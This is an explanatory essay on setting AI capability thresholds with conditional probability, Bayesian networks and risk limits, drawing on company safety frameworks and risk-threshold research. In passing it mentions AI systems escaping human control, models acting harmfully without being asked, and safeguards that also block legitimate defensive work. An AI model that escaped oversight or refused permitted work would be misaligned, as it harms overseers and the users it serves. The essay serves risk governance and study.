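# Setting AI Capability Thresholds with Coherent Conditional Risk Models

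## Capability thresholds, if-then commitments and conditional probability

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers a required response, such as tighter security around the model or a delay in its release. The companies that build the most capable models publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which describe what the companies will test for and how they will respond to the results. A threshold makes sense only if models above it are much more dangerous than models below it. That difference depends on how likely serious harm is, given that a model has a particular capability. A conditional risk model estimates this probability. An analyst divides the path from capability to harm into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and combines the estimates. The risk model is coherent if all its probabilities are consistent with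 a single joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of events. Most published frameworks contain no conditional risk model, though each of their thresholds depends on an implicit one.

An if-then commitment ties a capability threshold to a required response. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment, or even further development, until they are. In Karnofsky's example on chemical and biological weapons, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person to the point of having "a substantial chance" of making and releasing a weapon of catastrophic power. The developer may deploy a model with that ability only in settings where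 a determined user would "reliably fail" to get the advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, where terrorists would be "highly unlikely" to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it.

The example already expresses probabilities in words, though Karnofsky puts no figures on them. He acknowledges that whether such a commitment is worthwhile depends on how much risk the weapons in question pose, and he assumes, for the sake of the example, a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

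### Thresholds in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a goal. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development if the model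 is Critical.

Other companies use similar language. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the industry's cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Amazon's depends on whether a model gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker. Uplift is the increase in danger that the AI model causes over what would exist without it. Microsoft's threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" and Google's to "sufficient uplift". The paper also quotes Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in 2026.

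OpenAI's wording is also changing. In the 2025 text, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level in Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported eleven days later that the rewriting was still under way. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, restated the two conditions in nearly the same words, and judged that its new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later. At the end of that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI therefore applied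 the April 2025 thresholds in its most serious case, and it has already announced that it will change the document they come from.

### The claim inside a threshold

A company that sets a capability threshold at X and attaches safeguards Y to it commits itself to three statements. In these, P(A|B) is the probability of A given B, and t is the highest probability of harm the company would tolerate. A stated limit of this kind is called a risk threshold.

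P(harm | capability at X or above, no new safeguards) > t

P(harm | capability below X, no new safeguards) ≤ t

P(harm | capability at X or above, safeguards Y) ≤ t

If the top line is false, the company is paying for safeguards it does not need, and if the middle one is false, it is releasing dangerous models without them. OpenAI made the claim in the last line about Astra on September 1. A test score alone cannot establish any of the three, because each also depends on who would misuse the model, how hard they would try, and how strong the world's defenses are.

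OpenAI comes closest to stating the claim in its 2025 table, under "Associated risk of severe harm". That column links the High biological threshold to a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups with known agents, which is a conditional probability without numbers. OpenAI does quantify the harm, defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May OpenAI (2026) announced a companion document for Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The companion sets a lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and OpenAI writes there that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm. However, the companion's cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical descriptions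 without attaching probabilities to them.

### What the Berkeley group objected to

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity found several faults in the cyber thresholds they collected, most obviously vagueness. The thresholds depend largely on the words "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably", which nobody defines, so two honest assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Worse, the meaning of these words can shift as models improve.

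Some thresholds do include figures. Magic, a small developer, wrote of cutting an expert attacker's costs "by at least 10x". Meta specified software flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. A 2023 trial version of OpenAI's framework suggested that doubling an operator's productivity could count as high risk. OpenAI later dropped this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Such figures make a threshold easier to apply, but they measure ability and leave the probability of harm unstated.

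Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. Many frameworks compare a new model with the AI models already available, but they should compare it with people working without AI. Suppose each new model makes attacks 20% more likely to succeed than its predecessor did, and assessors decide each time that 20% is not "meaningful". After five models, attacks are about two and a half times as likely to succeed, yet no model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline, but its High cyber threshold refers only to "existing" bottlenecks. OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, provided that it says so publicly and the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

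The scope of the assessment is often unclear as well. An expert with good hacking tools will get far more out of a model than a novice with a chat window, so a threshold that doesn't specify the user omits much of what determines the harm. OpenAI's High cyber threshold does not specify a user. The 2025 wording of its Critical threshold began with "a tool-augmented model". The September 2026 restatement has only "the model", although elsewhere on the same page OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access".

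Jackson and colleagues also object to yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model above the cut-off as risky and a model below it as safe. Some cut-off is necessary, because a company either releases a model or does not. The problem is that these cut-offs are set on capability, without using probabilities, so they cannot reflect that a model is probably just short of X, or that there are more attackers than when the company set the cut-off.

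The Berkeley group's remaining complaint is that companies concentrate on spectacular new abilities, such as breaking unaided into a fully patched corporate network, and neglect the gradual improvement of ordinary attacks. In January 2026 the group called the spectacular cases "low-probability, high-impact events". By September Astra had built working chains of exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so the companies' attention to such abilities now looks more justified. The point about ordinary attacks still holds, and the group's own example of a network is about phishing.

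### Conditional probability in one example

The proposed remedy is the Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never loop back to the same variable. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables whose arrows lead into it. A simple example has three yes-or-no variables: capability (whether the model has ability X), attempt (whether anyone tries to use the model for a serious attack within a year) and harm (whether severe harm follows). An arrow runs from capability to attempt because a better tool tempts more people. Capability and attempt each have an arrow to harm because an attack has to take place and its success depends on how good the model's help is. The numbers in the tables are invented.

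| Variable | Condition | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | none | 20% |
| Attempt | capability present | 30% |
| Attempt | capability absent | 10% |
| Harm | attempt made, capability present | 10% |
| Harm | attempt made, capability absent | 1% |
| Harm | no attempt, with or without capability | 0% |

Suppose 10,000 models look alike before testing. Of the 2,000 that have the capability, 600 attract an attempt, and 60 of those attempts end in severe harm. Of the 8,000 that lack it, 800 attract an attempt, and 8 of those attempts end in severe harm.

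The conditional probability P(A|B) is the share of cases with B in which A also occurs, or P(A and B) / P(B). Among the models with the capability, 60 in 2,000 lead to harm, so P(harm | capability) is 3%. Among those without it, the figure is 8 in 8,000, or 0.1%. If the company tolerates 1%, a threshold at X is in the right place. If its safeguards would cut an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 2%, 12 of the 2,000 capable models would lead to harm, or 0.6%, so the commitment would bring the risk within the company's tolerance.

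The law of total probability gives the overall risk when nobody knows which kind of model this is. Multiply the risk in each case by the probability of the case, and add:

P(harm) = P(harm | capability) × P(capability) + P(harm | no capability) × P(no capability) = 0.03 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0068

In total, 68 of the 10,000 models cause harm, and 60 of those 68 have the capability. P(capability | harm) is therefore 88%, while P(harm | capability) is 3%. People often confuse the two. Someone who learned that nearly all AI-assisted disasters involved highly capable models might conclude that highly capable models nearly always lead to disaster, and would overestimate that probability by a factor of about thirty.

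Bayes' rule converts one kind of conditional probability into the other, and it is how a test result enters the calculation:

P(capability | pass) = P(pass | capability) × P(capability) / P(pass)

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 models have the capability, and that 90% of the models with it and 20% of the models without it pass a test. Then 1,800 models with the capability pass, and so do 1,600 without it. Passing the test raises the probability that a model has the capability from 20% to 1,800 in 3,400, or about 53%. Failing lowers it to 200 in 6,600, or about 3%.

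After a pass, then, the probability that the model has the capability is close to 50%. The probability of harm is nonetheless 1.6%, above the tolerated 1%, because the 3% risk with the capability is so much larger than the 0.1% risk without it. With these numbers, the company should act once the capability is more than about 31% likely. OpenAI already does something similar. It responded to Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as over a threshold on that ground alone. OpenAI has not published how unlikely a capability must be before it counts as ruled out. Too much caution also has drawbacks. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company admitted the limits on Astra would also block some legitimate defensive work.

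Three variables hardly need a diagram, but with ten yes-or-no variables, an analyst needs 1,023 separate numbers to describe every combination. If no variable has more than two arrows leading into it, the analyst needs at most 35. Leaving out arrows reduces the count, but each omission is an assumption about the world. For instance, leaving out the arrow from capability to attempt would imply that attackers try equally often whatever the model can do. The example also excludes harmful actions that the model takes without being asked, because it has a zero in the "no attempt" row. For Astra, OpenAI planned for such actions as well as for malicious users.

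### Testing models and questioning experts

The numbers in such tables come from two activities that are both called elicitation. OpenAI uses "capability elicitation" to mean getting the best performance it can out of a model, with good tools and few refusals. Risk analysts use "expert elicitation" to mean a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people. It is clearer to call OpenAI's activity "capability testing" and keep "elicitation" for obtaining probabilities from people.

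Testing bears mainly on the capability row. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment that would go further and measure the chance of harm given an attempt. Determined novices would be given the model and basic equipment and asked to produce and release a weapon, and their success would be compared with that of a group without the model. This would be too dangerous to run, but researchers can approximate it, at some expense, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous pathogen. Most actual tests are much simpler, often questions about biology or chemistry, and are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is therefore probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it.

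Under Bayes' rule, passing an easy test is weak evidence of capability because P(pass | no capability) is high. Leaked answers also raise this probability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. The company built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws and added expert assessments before it settled on the Critical rating. A fail can also mislead, because better prompting or more tools might have turned it into a pass, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

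Testing a model does not show how many people will attempt an attack, so analysts have to estimate that row, and much of the harm row, by asking experts on attackers and defences and using whatever records exist.

### The case for thresholds in words

Companies have decent reasons for describing capabilities instead of just writing down probabilities. A team can find out in days or weeks whether a model builds a working exploit, but nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe. Describing a capability also gives test designers a definite target and lets a company plan. If it expects models with ability X in two years, it knows what its security team has to finish by then. Despite their criticism, Jackson and colleagues expect capability tests to remain among the most important parts of setting thresholds.

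The better argument, to my mind's eye of the policy-maker at least, is about agreement.

Karnofsky points out that people who expect a dangerous capability within months and people who doubt it will ever arrive can agree to the same if-then commitment. The first group expects the commitment to bring in safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little beyond some testing. The same people might argue for years over P(harm | X). OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence that a threshold stated in words can work. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and strengthened its protections without a published probability.

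The disagreement returns when someone has to judge the safeguards. One signatory may believe that capability X brings a 3% chance of catastrophe and another that it brings 0.03%, so they will want very different levels of protection from Y. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for an earlier model. Refusals are only one of several layers of protection, but an attacker whom the model refuses can try again, and the refusal rate alone is not enough to determine how far the probability of severe harm has fallen, or whether it has fallen far enough.

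## Deriving a capability threshold from a tolerable level of risk

Judging whether safeguards have lowered a risk enough requires deciding how much risk is tolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that AI companies first set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then make most of their decisions by comparing test results with the capability thresholds. For example, a company might set a risk threshold under which the probability of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

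A risk model connects the two kinds of threshold. An analyst can use it to look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Companies were already building such models in 2024, but Koessler and colleagues thought the companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and paid little attention to how probable that was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same habit. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because attackers may be few or defenses good, but they can also be too lax.

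### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts grade models from 0 to 4 on how much they help with one kind of attack. For each level, they estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe if a company releases a model at that level without new safeguards. A level 0 model gives no useful help, so its estimate of 0.20% is the baseline risk. The company is willing to add 0.10 percentage points to that, or an average of one extra catastrophe every thousand years.

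| Capability level | Yearly P(harm) | Added by the model | Share of added risk that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.22% | 0.02 points | none |
| 2 | 0.27% | 0.07 points | none |
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.25 points | 60% |
| 4 | 1.20% | 1.00 point | 90% |

The added risk first exceeds the limit at level 3, so the capability threshold belongs there. If a model adds risk D and the limit is L, safeguards have to remove at least a fraction 1 − L/D of that risk. At level 3 that is 1 − 0.10/0.25, or 60%. Safeguards that remove only 60% would leave 0.40 points of added risk at level 4, four times the limit. The company therefore needs a second, stricter commitment at level 4, much as OpenAI has both a High and a Critical level.

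The threshold also depends on what the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rules for rocket launches, which used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) and now allow 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. If the company in the example has to spread its 0.10 points evenly over four kinds of attack, each gets 0.025, and the threshold for the kind considered here drops to level 2. The time period matters too. A limit on harm within twelve months suits a company's yearly planning, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, and victims after the twelve months would not be counted.

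Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With a lower limit of 0.05 points, the level 2 model would still need any cheap safeguards available.

### Why risk estimates should not decide alone

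Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. The public cares about harm, and a capability that sounds alarming may cause little of it. Risk also gives a company a common unit for comparing threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Otherwise, it might tolerate ten times as much danger from one as from the other without noticing. A limit set in advance is also harder to loosen, whereas a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable, whatever it turns out to be. Finally, regulators can fix the limit in law and leave companies free to find better safeguards than those known today.

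The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates rest on risk models and expert judgment, which handle rare events poorly and miss dangers that no one has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and weak points in society's defenses.

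The worked example shows how much this matters if the analysts have misjudged the added risk by the same factor at every level. The threshold stays at level 3 if the true figures are between about 0.4 and 1.4 times the estimates. If they are ten times the estimates, even a level 1 model adds 0.20 points, and the threshold falls to level 1. If they are a tenth of the estimates, level 4 adds exactly 0.10 points and the company needs no threshold. Errors of a factor of ten are quite possible for events this rare.

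Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because tests of capability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. They think risk estimates should inform those thresholds but not determine them. A company with good reason to distrust its risk estimates might keep a threshold that conflicts with them. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, before going ahead.

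A threshold at level 3 is still only as reliable as the estimate of 0.25 used to set it. The advantage is that analysts make this uncertain estimate once, before the company has a finished model it wants to sell, and outsiders have time to examine it.

A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and dividing a risk into stages, so that one person estimates, for example, the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another estimates the chance of releasing it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the sensible check that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model is over the limit.

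### Test error and the safety margin

So far the company has known its model's level. In practice it has only a test score. Suppose a model scores at level 2, and the company works out from the test's past errors that the model has a 65% chance of really being at level 2, a 30% chance of being at level 3 and a 5% chance of being at level 4. The expected addition to the risk is the average over the three levels, weighted by their probabilities:

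0.65 × 0.07 + 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.1705

The total is about 0.17 points, well over the limit, even though the score is below the threshold. The 5% chance of level 4 contributes more to the total than the 65% chance of level 2. The company should therefore act on a score of level 2, which leaves a safety margin of one level before the risk itself becomes too high.

Tests would have to be much better to allow a smaller margin. Ruling out level 4 would lower the expected addition only to about 0.13 points, so the company would also have to reduce the chance of level 3 to one in six. Alternatively, it could add safeguards that remove 41% of the added risk, if they work equally well at every level.

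Another possible rule uses a high percentile of the added risk, such as the 90th, instead of the average. There is a 90% chance that the true addition does not exceed the 90th percentile. This rule can be stricter or looser than one based on the average, although it sounds more cautious.

| Chances of the model's true level | Average addition | 90th percentile | Over the limit of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
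| 65% level 2, 30% level 3, 5% level 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | by both rules |
| 85% level 1, 15% level 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | by the percentile only |
| 94% level 2, 6% level 4 | 0.13 | 0.07 | by the average only |

The last row is worrying because the 90th percentile leaves out the worst tenth of cases, which here includes a 6% chance of the most dangerous level. If the limit is on the probability of harm, the company should compare it with the average, because by the law of total probability the average is the added probability of harm given what the company knows. The percentile rule controls how often the company releases a model whose true level is over the threshold. That's worth controlling, especially if the company doubts its own risk figures, but for catastrophes the percentile rule seems safer as a second check than as a replacement for the average.

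Koessler and colleagues do not choose between the two rules. They explain that a stricter limit leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers, and they recommend a larger margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

### Learning of a capability and releasing a model

The expression P(harm | level 3) can be read as either the risk that someone should expect on learning that a level 3 model exists, or the risk that would follow if a company released one. Statisticians call the first conditioning and the second intervening, which they mark with the word "do", as in P(harm | do(release)).

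The two differ because a capability is also evidence about the rest of the world. When one company reaches level 3, its rivals have often reached it too, or soon will, so attackers may have strong tools even if the company keeps its own model locked up. Suppose that 0.45% is the yearly risk once this company has released its level 3 model into such a world, and that the risk would be 0.38% if the company withheld it. The effect of the release is then

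P(harm | level 3, do(release)) − P(harm | level 3, do(withhold)) = 0.07 points

which is within the limit. If releasing a level 4 model would still add more than 0.10 points, the threshold moves up from level 3 to level 4.

Past data can also make a release look safer than it is. If companies have released level 3 models only when defenders were well prepared, few attacks will have followed. An analyst who relied on that record alone would underestimate the effect of a release when defenders are less prepared, and would set the threshold too high.

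A company deciding whether to release a model needs the effect of the intervention, while a government planning its defenses has more use for the conditional figure, because it must prepare for the total risk regardless of who causes it. There are also more than two possible interventions. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring of AI risk, points out that risk is not a fixed property of a model and may change with the conditions of deployment. Releasing a model to a few vetted customers, for example, has its own probability of harm and therefore its own threshold.

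Koessler and colleagues borrow a related "but for" test from law, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. They add that this test may not be enough, because a model can contribute slightly to a vast number of harms. A limit might therefore cover only direct effects, including attacks by malicious users but not job losses from AI.

The but-for test can miss risk that several companies create together. If two companies each release a level 3 model and attackers need only one, the harm would still have occurred if just one of the companies had not released its model. By this test, neither release adds any risk, although together they add 0.25 points. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that each company will behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

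### Added risk and total risk

The limit in the example applies to marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They would state the addition in percentage points, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, largely from historical rates, and then estimates how much the models add. But if the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, there is no pre-AI risk to subtract.

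An absolute limit caps the total risk. In the example, a cap of 0.30% gives the same threshold as a marginal limit of 0.10 points, as long as the baseline stays at 0.20%. If attackers improve for unrelated reasons and the baseline rises to 0.25%, a level 2 model brings the total to 0.32%. The absolute limit then moves the threshold down to level 2, while the marginal limit leaves it at level 3. If the baseline rises above 0.30%, the absolute limit prevents companies from releasing even a harmless model. That seems unfair to the companies, although the total risk would indeed be too high.

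A marginal limit can fail in the opposite way, because it depends heavily on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists several baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. If a rival has already released a level 3 model and the company takes the resulting 0.45% as its baseline, its own level 3 model may add almost no risk, in which case the threshold moves to level 4. Comparing each model with the company's previous one allows the gradual drift that Jackson and colleagues criticized in the cyber thresholds. *Open Problems* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

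The question is most pressing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that releasing a model adds little risk if its capabilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. However, comparing the model with those alternatives on the day of release does not show how much harm may follow, because users can later retrain it in ways that weaken its protections. The framework therefore calls for explicit triggers for new comparisons. New comparisons would help with the next release, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the original decision to release needs a wide safety margin.

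### Who sets the tolerable level

So far, companies have mostly set the tolerable level of risk themselves, usually without expressing it as a number. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", but the agreement allowed them to define these by capabilities alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of zero for the process of defining its risk tolerance. The reviewers found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable, or had considered how its approach compared with the norms of other industries.

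Existing figures tend to describe the size of the harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework that includes their thresholds, but the law lets them choose those thresholds and sets no maximum probability for such an incident. OpenAI's companion framework uses nearly the same figures. So does a draft federal bill from Anthropic, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model if at least 50 people were at imminent risk of death or serious harm, or if the model might cause at least $1 billion in property damage.

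The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets stricter procedural requirements, though companies still propose the tolerable level of risk themselves. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates to them. They must also justify how they decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and safeguards.

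Other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, have had numerical limits for decades, but there is no single figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues found three main ways of setting a limit: comparing with risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving; borrowing a figure from another industry; and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have borrowed a figure, yet the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, in a British standard for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels. In the worked example, a limit ten times stricter would move the threshold to level 1, and a limit ten times looser would remove the threshold entirely.

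Facts about accidents cannot explain a range that wide, so much of it must come from judgments about how much a life is worth, how much the benefits are worth and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. The argument that the choice is political rests on these judgments. A company collects the revenue from a risky release, while much of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the decision. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limit. They admit that agreement will be hard to reach, but companies already make the choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

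A committee of the British Parliament has taken the same position. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published on November 18, states that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers and industry. The first of the ten gaps it identifies in Britain's arrangements for AI safety is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Twelve days later, the committee's chair wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that the prime minister had picked up many of the report's principles. But Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety, and the committee notes that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models.

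The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has imagined a stronger version, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. For illustration, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the scenario's figures of a 75% probability of catastrophe if development runs at full speed and about 40% under the cap. A 40% risk could look acceptable only when compared with the 75%, and engineers have no special authority to make that comparison for everyone else.

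A government that set the risk limit but accepted companies' own risk estimates would not control the outcome. An estimate ten times too low moves a capability threshold as far as a limit ten times too high, and it is much harder for the public to notice. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators may have to produce their own risk estimates.

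## Building the network and filling in its probability tables

A company or regulator estimating risk has to build the model before asking anyone for probabilities. Most of the practical advice on this comes from other fields. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes a 1980s project that built a Bayesian network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees, based on the knowledge of one plant pathologist. The steps would be much the same for the risks of an AI model.

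### Variables, states and arrows

Henrion started with the decision whether to treat a tree with fungicide and the resulting cost to the orchard's owner. Henrion then worked outwards by asking questions such as "What could affect this?" and "What evidence would you look for?", leaving out whatever seemed unlikely to change the decision. This took about a day. For a capability threshold, the decision is whether to release a model, and the outcome is harm above a stated size. Starting from the harm helps keep out variables that are merely easy to measure.

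Each variable needs a definition precise enough that two people who saw the same events would agree on whether it came true. *Building Bayesian Networks*, a set of university lectures by Drużdżel (2024), lists a "clarity test" for this purpose. In the usual version, a definition passes if a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen could say whether the event occurs without asking what the definition means. "AI enables a serious cyberattack" fails this test. "Within twelve months of the model's release, a criminal group uses an exploit written by the model to cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident" is much better, though it leaves open whether ransom payments count as damage.

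The analyst also chooses the states each variable can take. Henrion gave most variables two states and allowed three or four for those most likely to affect the decision. Each state had a numerical definition. For example, "permanent damage" meant losing 60% of the fruit this year and 15% in every later year.

Arrows run from causes to effects, and every missing arrow is a claim of independence. To test such a claim, the analyst can ask the expert, "If you already knew the direct causes of this variable, would learning about that other one, which isn't among its effects, change your estimate?" If so, the network needs another arrow or another variable. The pathologist first drew arrows from records of cold weather to two variables, cold damage in the orchard and reports of cold damage in the region, but then realized that these two were still related even when the weather records were known.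 Adding a variable for the actual extent of cold damage in the region solved the problem, because it affected both, though nobody could observe it directly.

The same thing can happen with AI tests. Suppose a network has arrows from a capability to two test scores, but an expert who already knew the model's capability would still use one score to predict the other. Perhaps the answers to both tests leaked into the training data. Without a variable for leaked answers, the network would count the two inflated scores as separate evidence of capability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, report that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events, so this check is worth doing.

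### The size of the tables

A yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no causes needs 2^n probabilities, one for each combination of the causes' values, so three causes require 8, five require 32 and ten require 1,024. Tables also grow when variables have more states. If a variable and its three causes have three states each, the table has 81 entries, and a fourth three-state cause raises the number to 243.

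Experts cannot supply numbers on that scale with much care. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) describes a study in which ten experts on pollinators needed two days, including online follow-up, to agree on the meaning of 16 probabilities and estimate them. The organizers had wanted to give some causes more than two states but lacked the time. Better questioning helps, but not enough to keep up with a table that doubles in size with each new cause. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) sped up the work on a cancer-treatment network by letting doctors mark their answers on a scale labelled with both words and numbers.

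Some probabilities are also worth more effort to estimate than others. Henrion measures how much an error in P(x) matters by the difference P(y|x) − P(y|not x), which is how much P(y) changes as P(x) goes from 0 to 1. These differences multiply along a chain of causes. Each is normally smaller than 1, so an error at the start shrinks along the chain.

Evidence works differently, because the result can depend heavily on a small probability. At one point the pathologist's figures implied a 95% chance of cold damage in the region, and a 2.5% chance that there would be no reports of such damage if it had occurred. An absence of reports then lowers the probability of damage from 95% to 33%. If the 2.5% had been 10%, the probability would have fallen only to 67%. In AI, the corresponding figure is the chance that a model with a dangerous capability fails the test for it. This chance is usually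 small, and a company that treats a failed test as evidence that the capability is absent needs to estimate it carefully.

### Noisy-OR and the leak

To shrink a table, modelers usually ask experts for a few of its numbers and calculate the rest from an assumption about how the causes combine. The best-known assumption is the noisy-OR, in which each cause has a separate chance of producing the effect.

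Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group might obtain a working exploit because it has an AI model that can find software flaws (a 0.2 chance of success), because it has access to a black market (0.3), or because it has a contact inside the target company (0.4). There is also a 0.05 chance that it gets the exploit in some way the analyst has not thought of. This last number is the leak. The group fails only if every route fails, so

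P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … for the causes that are present

With all three causes present, this is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.68. The leak acts as one more cause that is always present, and *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (Provan, 2013) models it like any other cause. Three causes require four numbers instead of a table of eight, and ten causes require eleven instead of 1,024.

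The wording of the question matters, because an expert asked "How likely is the group to succeed if it has only the AI model?" will probably include the unknown routes in the answer. The formula would then count the leak again with every cause. Henrion's correction divides each (1 − pᵢ) by (1 − leak), which lowers the result from 0.68 to 0.63. With a leak of 0.2, it would lower the result from 0.73 to about 0.48.

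Henrion checked the noisy-OR against full tables that the pathologist had already filled in. For late-season growth, the pathologist gave a probability of 0.6 after a warm fall, 0.8 after late pruning and 0.9 after both, where the formula gives 0.91. For another symptom with three causes, the formula used 5 numbers instead of 18, and its largest error was 0.15. These results are good, but they come from one expert and one subject.

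Wider surveys are less encouraging. Vomlel, Kratochvíl and Kratochvíl (2023) cite a study of existing networks built without the noisy-OR or its extension to several states, the noisy-MAX. The study found that these formulas could approximate about half of the networks' tables. An analyst who applies the noisy-OR everywhere should therefore expect many bad fits and needs a way to find them.

### Capabilities that are dangerous only in combination

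The noisy-OR requires that each cause can produce the effect alone and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. Dangerous capabilities can easily violate both conditions.

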